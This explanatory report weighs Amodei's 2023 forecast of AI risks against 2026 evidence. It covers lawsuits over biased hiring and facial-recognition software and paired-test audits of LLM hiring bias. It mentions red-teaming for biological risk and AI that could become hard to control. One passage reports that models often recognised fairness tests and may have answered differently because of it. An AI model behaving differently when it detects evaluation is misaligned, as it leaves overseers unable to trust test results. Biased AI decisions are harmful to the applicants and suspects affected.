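# AI bias and misinformation today, and the forecast of AI-assisted dangerous science

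## The forecast: bias and misinformation first, dangerous science next

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can treat some groups of people worse than others for no good reason, or state things that are false. It might also help someone do dangerous science, such as making a biological weapon. In July 2023, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the United States Senate that unfair treatment and false information were already problems, and that help with dangerous science could follow in two to three years. That period ended in July 2026, so readers can now compare the forecast with the record.

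### The testimony of July 2023

Amodei spoke on July 25, 2023, at a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) sorted the risks of AI into three "buckets" by when people would face them.

The short-term risks were those that already existed or soon would: privacy, copyright, bias and fairness in a model's outputs, factual accuracy, and the potential to generate misinformation or propaganda. The medium-term risks were two to three years away. Anthropic projected that by then AI systems might be so much better at science and engineering that people could misuse them for large-scale destruction, particularly in biology. Amodei also named cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear technology, and thought that rapid scientific gains could change the balance of power between nations. The long-term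 risks came from systems that act in the world with little human direction. People might find such systems hard to control, and at the extreme a sufficiently powerful one could threaten humanity as a whole, though Amodei did not say when.

Most of the testimony is about the medium term. Amodei called the short-term risks "certainly important" but noted that they were in the news every day, and asked the senators to look at biology instead.

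Other witnesses described a similar order, according to *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record of the hearing. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, spoke of immediate risks such as discrimination, growing ones such as disinformation, and later ones such as loss of control over superhuman AI. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, listed bias and disinformation among the risks that people already recognized. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the session, said that several witnesses had put the most severe biological dangers about two years away. Anthropic was not the only organization testing for these dangers. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, told a Senate forum in December 2023 that his firm had been working with AI developers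 since February to reduce the risk of misuse in biology.

### What the forecast rested on

The first of Amodei's two reasons for the date was the pace of progress. He measured the power of an AI system, roughly, by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips, and the efficiency of the training methods. The number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five each year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling about once a year. Together, those rates multiply the total by roughly 6 to 20 each year, or by about 30 to 8,000 over the period of the forecast. These figures measure what goes into a model, not how much a given increase would help a person in a laboratory.

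The forecast also rested on a study of large language models. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks in language; ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are built on LLMs. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), which Anthropic published the day after the hearing, describes the study. Over six months, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful biological information out of the company's model, a practice known as red teaming. They worked without the monitoring and enforcement tools that Anthropic used on its public product. The models sometimes produced accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, rarely in most of the areas studied but often in others. Larger models seemed more capable.

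Amodei summarized these findings in the testimony. He said that certain steps in using biology to cause harm require knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in a textbook, and that the models of 2023 could fill in some of those steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that models two to three years later would fill in all of the steps, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

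This evidence was thin, at least in the form that outsiders could see. Anthropic withheld the details as too sensitive to publish, so readers had to trust the experts' judgment. The company also thought an LLM probably still offered only a small advantage over the internet alone, and it still wanted to run an experiment comparing LLMs with a search engine. The forecast date came from extending a trend.

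Amodei predicted what models would be able to supply by 2026 if nobody restrained them, not that a biological attack would happen by then. Anthropic had already begun to use safeguards, which are measures that stop or detect harmful use, by changing how it trained its model and adding automatic filters. If no attack occurs, the forecast may have been wrong, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried. Tests of models with their safeguards switched off are therefore a better check on the forecast than the absence of an attack. The forecast also put no number on "substantial risk", so a model that fell short in 2026 would count against it without quite refuting it.

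### The basic terms

Bias here means a systematic difference in how a system treats or describes groups of people, when the task does not justify that difference. A lender's model is biased if it turns down women more often than men with the same finances, but it may be working correctly if it turns down more people with large unpaid debts.

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive. A hallucination is a false statement that a model makes up and presents as fact, such as a citation to a court case that never took place. Every hallucination is therefore misinformation, but it becomes disinformation only when someone passes it on to deceive.

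Dual-use knowledge is knowledge that serves both beneficial work, such as vaccines, and harmful work. Scientists also need tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions do not fully convey, such as a baker's feel for when dough is ready. Tacit knowledge was central to an early dispute about the forecast. In 2023, skeptics argued that everything a would-be attacker needed was already on Google. Amodei replied in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that this had never been true, because a search engine could not supply certain key steps or a large amount of practical know-how.

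Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the internet alone. If 20 out of 100 people complete a task using the internet, and 30 out of 100 do so when they also have an LLM, the uplift is ten percentage points, or 50% more successes. The baseline matters because a model that gives people alarming facts provides no uplift if they could find the same facts just as fast with a search engine. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, similarly defines an uplift study as a comparison between people who have an AI model and people who have some relevant alternative.

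### Two readings of "evolve"

The forecast could be summarized as AI's harms evolving from bias and misinformation to dangerous science, but "evolving" is ambiguous. It could mean that new harms join the old ones as models grow more capable, or that one harm turns into the next or causes it.

Amodei's testimony supports only the claim that later risks add to earlier ones. He sorted risks by when they begin and nowhere suggested that the early ones would end. He said that growing capability brings on each group in turn, and that work on the more imminent risks can "serve as practice" for the distant ones. Such practice connects the work of managing the risks, but it does not make one harm the cause of another. The closest he came to describing one risk turning into another was a remark that AI's effects on employment probably take a different form in each period, and he mentioned employment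 precisely because it did not fit his grouping by time. He did not explain how a biased hiring tool or a flood of false news stories would lead to a biological weapon.

If harms only add up, evidence about one stage is not evidence about the next. Court cases over biased software cannot make AI-assisted biology more likely, and a developer could remove every trace of bias from a model without changing what it can explain about viruses. There is also no reason to expect the early harms to fade when later ones arrive, though they may get less attention. Bengio and colleagues covered bias in the 2025 edition of their report but left it out in 2026, when they narrowed their subject to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. They presented this as a change of scope that left fairness and human rights to other bodies, not as a finding that the problem had passed.

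### Harm from false output, harm from true output

Misinformation, such as an invented medical fact, harms people who rely on it because it is false. But dangerous scientific help has to be accurate to do harm, since a person trying to make a weapon gets nowhere with invented instructions. Anthropic said in 2023 that doing harm with biology often means stringing together many pieces of accurate information, and that a single output that sounds harmful is not enough.

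Reliability matters so much because one wrong step can ruin a whole task. A source that is right nine times in ten will get all the steps of a ten-step task right only about 35 percent of the time, if its errors are independent. At 99 percent accuracy per step, it will succeed about 90 percent of the time. Real users can check an answer and try again, so this calculation is only an illustration, but the unreliability Amodei reported in 2023 seems to have been a form of protection.

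Progress on factual accuracy, one of the short-term problems, can worsen the medium-term risk, a connection Amodei did not draw out in the testimony. A more accurate model is a better source for students and doctors, but also for a person with bad intentions, unless something else prevents it. Developers try to reduce hallucination by making the model more accurate, but to prevent dangerous help they have to make it withhold or block answers that may be perfectly accurate. When the knowledge is dual-use, this can hinder legitimate research, since a vaccine researcher may need the same answer.

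The harms can also be grouped by intent. Bengio and colleagues class hallucination as a malfunction, because the system fails to do what its user wanted, and help with weapons as malicious use. Disinformation is false, like a hallucination, but it also belongs under malicious use because someone wanted the falsehood. Bias is the hardest harm to classify by whether the output is true or false. Each rejection letter from a biased hiring tool may contain no false statement, and the harm shows only when someone compares many decisions across groups.

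### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Researchers study these harms with different methods, and the methods do not answer the same questions.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Case records, such as court rulings and official investigations | That a harm happened to particular people | How common the harm is, since many cases never come to light |
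| Audits, which compare a system's results across groups | That a system treats groups differently, and by how much | How much damage the difference does in everyday use |
| Experiments, for example on persuasion | That AI output changes what participants believe or do | Whether the effect lasts, or appears outside the study |
| Theory | What follows from a set of assumptions | Whether the assumptions hold |
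| Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks | What a model can answer or design | Whether a person could put the answers to use |
| Human trials | Whether people do better with AI than with the internet alone | Whether the result carries over to real weapons work, or to newer models |
| Observed misuse | That someone tried to use a real system for harm | How many attempts went unnoticed, and whether any would have worked |
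| Surveys and forecasts | What informed people expect, and how far they disagree | Whether they are right |

The two stages of the forecast rest on different kinds of evidence. Bias and misinformation have already harmed people, so much of the evidence comes from case records and audits. For dangerous biology, nobody can ethically run the real experiment, so researchers test models and volunteers on substitute tasks and can only infer the real risk from the results.

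Epoch AI, a research organization, found that AI systems had come close to perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk, after mostly scoring below human experts in early 2023. It also judged that many questions in one of these tests, the WMDP benchmark, were closer to a science quiz than to practical work. Bengio and colleagues describe a general "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the world. Human trials test this more directly, but the early ones were small, and models improved so fast that the results soon went out of date.

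Amodei's later statements leave some doubt about how to score the forecast. In January 2026, he wrote that by mid-2025 LLMs might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. But later in 2026, in the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that AI had already created serious risks to cybersecurity and that biological risks "may soon follow".

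## Court cases and investigations of biased AI decisions

Amodei listed bias among the harms that already existed in 2023 or soon would. Courts and regulators have examined several allegedly biased AI systems. A Dutch regulator and an American judge have both found discrimination, though much of the fault lay with the officials who used the software. In the most closely watched lawsuit, against the software company Workday, the court has not yet ruled on whether discrimination occurred.

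### Mobley v. Workday

Workday, a California company, sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using the software and was rejected every time. In June 2021 he complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, which dismissed the complaint in November 2022. He sued in February 2023, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). The plaintiffs say some rejections came within hours, and they doubt that a person read those applications, as Dayton's BIN 1340 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Mobley's résumé names Morehouse College, a historically Black college, so software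 could in principle infer his race from it.

One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, extracts the skills from a job posting and an applicant's materials and rates the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The plaintiffs allege that another tool learned from each company's current staff, detected which kinds of candidate the employer disfavored, and recommended fewer of them. Workday responded that this tool only connects employers to other companies' AI, but the company offered no evidence for this at the hearing, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Workday also said that employers can switch off or ignore its AI features.

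The case rests on a legal theory called disparate impact. The plaintiffs must show that a seemingly neutral practice causes significantly worse outcomes for a protected group, but they do not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but in July 2024 she let the disparate-impact claims go ahead. She contrasted Workday's tools with a spreadsheet, as Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly did take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

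On May 16, 2025, Lin let the age claim proceed as a nationwide "collective", which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. She reasoned that they had enough in common because Workday's AI had allegedly made all of them compete on unequal terms. The order settled little about the facts, because at that stage the plaintiffs needed only plausible allegations. Its immediate effect was to let them notify other applicants, of whom there were many. According to Labor and Employment Law Insights, Workday said that about 1.1 billion applications had been rejected through its system in the relevant period.

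On June 22, 2026, Lin refused to dismiss claims under California law, as Claims Journal reported in *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday had argued that the state's law did not cover people outside California who were applying for jobs elsewhere. Lin held that it could cover them because the alleged conduct took place at the company's California headquarters. She also declined to dismiss a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs, such as gaps in their employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, without deciding whether it was true. Workday called the lawsuit's claims false. It said its technology looks only at job qualifications, it tests its products for harm to protected groups, and its tools do not make hiring decisions.

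In May 2026 the court ruled that Workday could keep its bias tests of Candidate Skills Match confidential, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. In May and again in July, the court also declined to make Workday hand over applicant data from the employers that use its software, because those employers own the data and Workday cannot freely open their accounts. The obvious way to measure a disparate impact is to compare how the software rates older and younger applicants, but Workday says the data that the plaintiffs did obtain contains no ages.

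In September the plaintiffs asked to bring the case on behalf of much larger classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argued that for the overwhelming majority of these people, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It also said that applicants reported the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from the nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because people join such a lawsuit after being rejected, so they would probably report rejections from both groups whether or not the software made things worse.

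No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates, and Mobley's run of rejections cannot show whether it does. The plaintiffs cite testimony that Workday's system handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 and more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would get no offers. Applicants differ in how well they suit the jobs they apply for, and with so many people applying, some will have such a run without any bias. Lin will hear the plaintiffs' September request and Workday's request to break up the age collective on March 9, 2027.

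### Wrongful arrests after facial-recognition matches

Police facial-recognition software compares a picture of a suspect, often a frame from a security camera, with a database of known faces and returns the closest matches. If the culprit is not in the database, every face the software returns belongs to an innocent person.

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family and held him overnight. The next day detectives showed him a picture of the suspect in a store that sold watches, and it was plainly someone else, according to Nautilus's *The Bias in the Machine* (2020). The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the police on his behalf. Yu and Wessler of the ACLU write that the settlement bars Detroit officers from requesting an arrest warrant based only on a facial-recognition lead and a photo lineup. Detroit's facial-recognition searches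 have fallen 91 percent since 2023, according to an AI-written summary in the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026).

Police in other cities have also arrested the wrong person after a false face-recognition match. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect. In July 2025 US Marshals in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps, 50, at gunpoint while she was babysitting four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had obtained the warrant. Lipps is suing Fargo and a detective for $10 million, and alleges that they treated the software's result as enough to justify an arrest without other evidence, McConvey (2026) reports in *False FRT match prompts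 lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. Fargo police deny wrongdoing, according to *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026) by CaraComp, which sells face-recognition software.

A lawsuit that Robert Dillon filed in June 2026 describes how people can accept an error made by software. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's. A sheriff's office employee ran grainy surveillance photos through facial recognition software, which matched them to Dillon, a crabber who lived more than 300 miles away. News4JAX (2026) reported that police called it a 93 percent match. Such a score normally measures how similar two images are, not the chance that they show the same person.

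Police then put Dillon's photo in a lineup, and a restaurant employee picked it. The employee had not seen the crime, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026). The choice was also weaker evidence because the software had selected Dillon for his resemblance to the suspect, while the other photos showed random people. The suit alleges that police did not tell the court that an employee had called the suspect a regular customer, or that license-plate readers had not detected Dillon's car nearby. The prosecutor dropped the charges.

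Jacksonville Beach police declined to comment on the suit, and the two sheriff's offices Dillon is also suing did not answer questions from Jacksonville Today (2026). Jacksonville Sheriff T.K. Waters had earlier said he would "probably kick you out of my office" if an officer offered a facial-recognition hit as grounds for arrest, according to Kiowa County Press' *Law enforcement relied too heavily on AI*.

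A federal judge in Kentucky took a similar view in November 2026. Police in Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the case after he showed that he had not been at the bank. Judge S. Chad Meredith let Osorio's suit against the detective proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech reported in *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided whether he is liable.

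The best current count is 15 known cases in the United States, from the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). This is a minimum, and it seems not to include Osorio, since the ACLU's list of states omits Kentucky. Other counts vary widely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March 2026, while Dillon's lawyers cited more than two dozen since 2019, according to News4JAX.

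The argument that facial recognition is biased rests on a pattern of errors, since any system makes some mistakes and one wrongful arrest is not by itself evidence of bias. Most of the people known to have been wrongfully arrested are Black, and tests have repeatedly found more false matches for people of color, women, and the young and old. But some victims are white, including Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who spent six months in jail over bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited. The pattern may also be partly due to whom the police search for and whose photos are in the databases, and no single arrest can separate these causes.

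Bias can also depend on where an organization installs the software. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters, and that false matches disproportionately affected customers in non-white neighborhoods. Staff searched an 11-year-old girl because of one such match. When the Federal Trade Commission brought a complaint in 2023, Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using the technology.

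The industry argues that the software is accurate and that its results are only leads. The Security Industry Association's *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns* (2021) cited government tests in which many leading systems were more than 99.7 percent accurate overall. The top 100 were more than 97.25 percent accurate even for the group on which they did worst. But in a search of millions of faces, even a small error rate can put innocent people on the list of possible matches, and security-camera pictures are often poor.

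### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Investigators found that in 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by the risk that they contained errors. Officials then checked the applications with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and non-citizens got higher risk scores.

In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority, the national privacy regulator, found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority had argued that it needed nationality to check whether people were entitled to the benefit, but a foreigner's entitlement depends on lawful residence, which officials could check without treating every non-Dutch applicant as a higher risk. The regulator also found that the tax authority had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities for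 years after it should have deleted them. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021.

Officials, not the model, made the decisions that cost families money. They could stop a family's payments, and the tax authority read the law so strictly that a missing document or a small unpaid contribution could oblige parents to repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros. Officials also labeled many parents deliberate fraudsters, which shut them out of ordinary repayment plans. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and some lost their homes. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the next month, after apologizing and promising at least €30,000 to each wronged parent.

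It is hard to say how much of this harm the model caused. Some of the worst-treated families came under suspicion when officials investigated whole childcare agencies for fraud, rather than through the model. The regulator's finding of discrimination is firm, but the ruinous repayments came from the law and how people applied it.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a US cost-cutting group that Elon Musk led, wanted to cancel grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) at the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship. Two staff members gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant and asked whether it related "at all to DEI". They asked for a yes or no, followed by a reason, in under 120 characters, according to Techdirt's *Court To DOGE Bros*. They did not define DEI for ChatGPT,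 Reader Supported News reported in *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*.

The administration canceled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, to scholars, writers and research institutions. ChatGPT supplied reasons for canceling a project about the whaling industry and another to transcribe Greek and Latin texts, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

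On May 7, 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that DOGE's cancellations of humanities grants violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. She found that DOGE had "blatantly used" race, gender and other protected traits, according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026). McMahon rejected the government's argument that ChatGPT, not its officials, made the decisions, and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", according to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*.

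The plaintiffs did not sue OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and McMahon's ruling does not establish that the model itself is biased. The officials were looking for grants on particular subjects and about particular groups of people, so the question they asked ChatGPT already contained much of the discrimination. ChatGPT let two people with little knowledge of the field work through a large number of grants quickly and gave them a written reason for each cancellation.

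### How bias enters

Unrepresentative data can also bias a system without anyone intending it. Suppose a company has mostly hired people in their twenties and thirties, and trains a model on its staff to recognize good candidates. The model will learn what those people have in common, including things that have little to do with skill, such as a recent graduation date. It has no examples of the older people who would have done well if the company had hired them. If the company follows the model's recommendations, next year's data will be even more lopsided. The plaintiffs in *Mobley* allege something close to this. Face-recognition software can go wrong in a similar way if its developers train it on too few faces from some groups.

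Developers can also introduce bias by choosing a poor stand-in for what they want to predict, which they often cannot measure directly. One health-care algorithm, for example, used patients' past costs to represent how sick they were. The Dutch model predicted errors in applications, but officials were looking for fraud. People who struggle with the language of a form may make more mistakes on it without being any less honest.

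Leaving race or age out of the data does not prevent either problem. A graduation year can indicate a person's approximate age, and an employment gap may reflect an illness. So Workday's statement that its software evaluates only qualifications is not a complete answer, even if true.

Finally, people can defer to the software. Police departments commonly have a rule that a match is only a lead, and according to Osorio's complaint, Florence had one. Officers often ignore these rules. A *Washington Post* investigation found that of 23 police departments with detailed records of their facial recognition use, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence, according to Biometric Update. A person who reviews the software's answer may not be an independent check, because the answer shapes what the person sees. Georgetown Law's *A Forensic Without the Science* concludes that software and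 human mistakes can compound each other. For example, at least seven of the wrongful arrests in Yu and Wessler's list followed a lineup in which the software had supplied the lookalike.

### What case records can and cannot establish

A court can make people produce documents and testify under oath, which is how the public learned what DOGE's staff had asked ChatGPT. Such records can often show step by step how a harm happened, but they are much less useful for estimating how common it is.

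People can complain about software only if they find out it was used, and Maryland police did not mention the software when they applied for the warrant against Kimberlee Williams. Many job applicants do not know when employers use AI to screen them, and experts have suggested this as one reason for the small number of lawsuits, according to a Reuters report republished by Claims Journal. The known wrongful arrests probably also overrepresent people with strong alibis, because someone who lived near the crime and was home alone would have had more trouble proving the mistake. The 15 cases since 2019 could mean a high or a low error rate, depending on how many searches police ran, and nobody has a national total of those searches.

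These records also don't show whether people would have done better without the software. Witnesses picked innocent people out of lineups long before the police had this software, and recruiters are biased too. A lawsuit records only the decision someone made with the software's help. To learn what people would have decided without it, researchers have to give the same applications or photographs to people and to the software, and compare the results.

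## Paired tests and statistical audits of bias

Researchers often use paired tests to measure how differently a system treats groups. They give the system two inputs that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as a name, and compare the results. In hiring, these tests have produced conflicting results about which groups large language models favor, and the gaps in the newest models look small. Audits that compare outcomes across groups have found larger gaps in a health-care algorithm and in British police software.

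### How a paired test works

Economists first used the method on human employers. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with distinctively White names got 50 percent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. In a later experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies, distinctively Black names lowered the callback rate by 2.1 percentage points.

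Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, copied this design with 14 LLMs in place of the employers. They took 6,006 real job postings and made up four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model read each application separately and answered yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

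Only pairs in which the two applicants got different answers can show bias. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs. It said yes to the White-named applicant in 953 of them and to the Black-named applicant in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.12 percent of all the pairs, so White names had an advantage of 2.12 percentage points. If names made no difference, the split would be roughly even, and one this lopsided would almost never occur by chance.

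Because the two résumés in a paired test differ only in the name, the test cannot show whether the software penalizes something that is more common in one group, such as a gap in employment. The plaintiffs suing Workday allege this kind of bias, so software could pass every test with swapped names and still do what they describe.

### Hiring audits that disagree

In 2024 the evidence seemed to point toward bias against Black applicants. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can find the résumés most similar to a job description. The study used more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions from nine occupations, and looked at whose résumés reached the top 10 percent. White names did significantly better in 85.1 percent of the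 tests and Black names in 8.6 percent.

Those percentages are how often a gap appeared, not how large it was, and they depended on the choice of names. To reflect the US population, Wilson and Caliskan had mostly used White names that were about 5.5 times as common in written text as the Black male names. When they chose equally common names, the pattern reversed, with Black names doing better in 51.9 percent of the tests and White names in 22.2 percent. The models may have been responding partly to how often a name appeared in their training data. That would not reduce the harm to a rejected applicant, but it makes the 85.1 percent figure a poor measure of how the models treat race itself.

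In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to score about 361,000 invented résumés for entry-level jobs from 0 to 100, assigning names and qualifications at random. Compared with similar White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher, and Black men 0.30 points lower. These differences are tiny, but they matter near a cutoff. If an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35 percent of applicants would get through. Black women's chances would be 1.7 percentage points higher than those of similar White men, and Black men's 1.4 points lower.

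A comparison of all Black applicants with all White ones would have shown almost no difference, because the advantage for Black women nearly canceled the penalty for Black men. The team later tested five models and summarized the results in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). All five scored women higher, and most scored Black men lower.

Gao and colleagues found no penalty for Black applicants in newer models. Nine of the 13 models released in 2024 or later favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Most also favored women, in one case by 5.8 points. The researchers suggest that developers first trained their models not to copy human prejudice, overcorrected, and have since moved toward neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this explanation, since its 2026 model showed no clear gap on race or gender. But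 the study included only one model from 2023, so the supposed trend starts from a single system.

Realistic detail can also create a gap between groups where a simple test finds none. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found almost no bias when they used plain prompts that told the models not to discriminate. When they added details such as a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates appeared, always in favor of Black and female candidates. They suspected that the company's language about diversity was responsible, but the gap remained after they deleted it.

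Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found the opposite bias, in favor of men, when they asked about pay. They turned 2,484 anonymous résumés into 12 versions each, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five older models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1 to 2.8 percent on average. The men's versions also used words such as "decisive" and the women's used words such as "empathetic", so this test did not isolate gender. In a smaller test with otherwise identical résumés, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four prompted to act as a senior expert.

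These conflicts do not seem to come only from differences between models. Each team tested a different set, but An, Gao, Keita and their colleagues all included GPT-3.5 and still disagreed about women. Across their tests, the model gave women higher scores but invited men to more interviews and estimated higher salaries for men. The teams may have used different releases of GPT-3.5, and their résumés differed too. Still, a model does not seem to have one fixed bias that any well-run test will find, so an employer would learn most from testing the exact question and documents it plans to use.

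### The newest models

An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time, but penalized some of them when ranking them side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether this also happened in hiring, lending and emergency medicine. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and changed only the names on the applications.

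None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, one or two would normally look significant by chance. In hiring, the shortlisting rates of Black and White applicants differed by only 0.2 percentage points. Black applicants received ratings about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, which could be a small real advantage or chance.

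The models usually recognized an obvious test. When the researchers showed them one application under four names and later asked what the request had been for, they identified a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. They also ranked the four candidates equal every time. They may have done this because they recognized the test, but they also declared a tie when the candidates differed only in a hobby. Vohra and Ravikiran then hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. The models volunteered that it was a fairness test only 2 percent of the time, and there was still no significant gap between the names.

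The first candidate on a list gained about a tenth of a place in the ranking, at least as much as any racial group gained or lost. An employer that always lists applicants alphabetically might therefore unfairly favor those whose names come early in the alphabet, whatever their race.

These are the most reassuring results so far, but the prompts were minimal, and Karvonen and Marks also found little bias with simple prompts. Nobody seems to have repeated the realistic version of the test on these newer models. The study also used only 12 basic profiles in each field.

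In the medical part, the models read descriptions of emergency patients, rated them, decided whether to escalate their care, and ranked them by priority. Their responses did not differ significantly by race, but the ranking test could rule out only penalties larger than about 0.23 places. It could therefore have missed a penalty as large as the biggest one in the charitable-aid study, which was 0.067 places.

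### A health-care algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

The best-known case of bias in health care involves an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. Race was not among the algorithm's inputs, so swapping patients' names or changing their recorded race would not have exposed the bias.

The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost, as a stand-in for how sick the patient was. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. They therefore had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. The researchers discovered this by comparing the scores of nearly 50,000 patients with their medical records. Of the patients whom the algorithm flagged for extra care, 17.7 percent were Black. The researchers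 calculated that the share would have been 46.5 percent if the algorithm had treated equally sick patients alike.

### The British test of police face matching

Testers of face recognition compare error rates across groups because no one can change only the race of a real face. In December 2025 the British government published the results of a test of the software that police use to search the Police National Database. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, against some 19 million photographs of people in custody, according to the government's *Summary* (2025).

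The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, describes the method in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. When a volunteer's own photograph was in the database, the software ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

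The bias appeared in 3,914 further searches, in which the volunteer was not in the database and any match was a mistake. How many mistakes the software makes depends on a threshold, the similarity score that a photograph must reach before the software reports it. At a threshold of 0.8, it made false matches in these shares of searches:

| Group | Searches with a false match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
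| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

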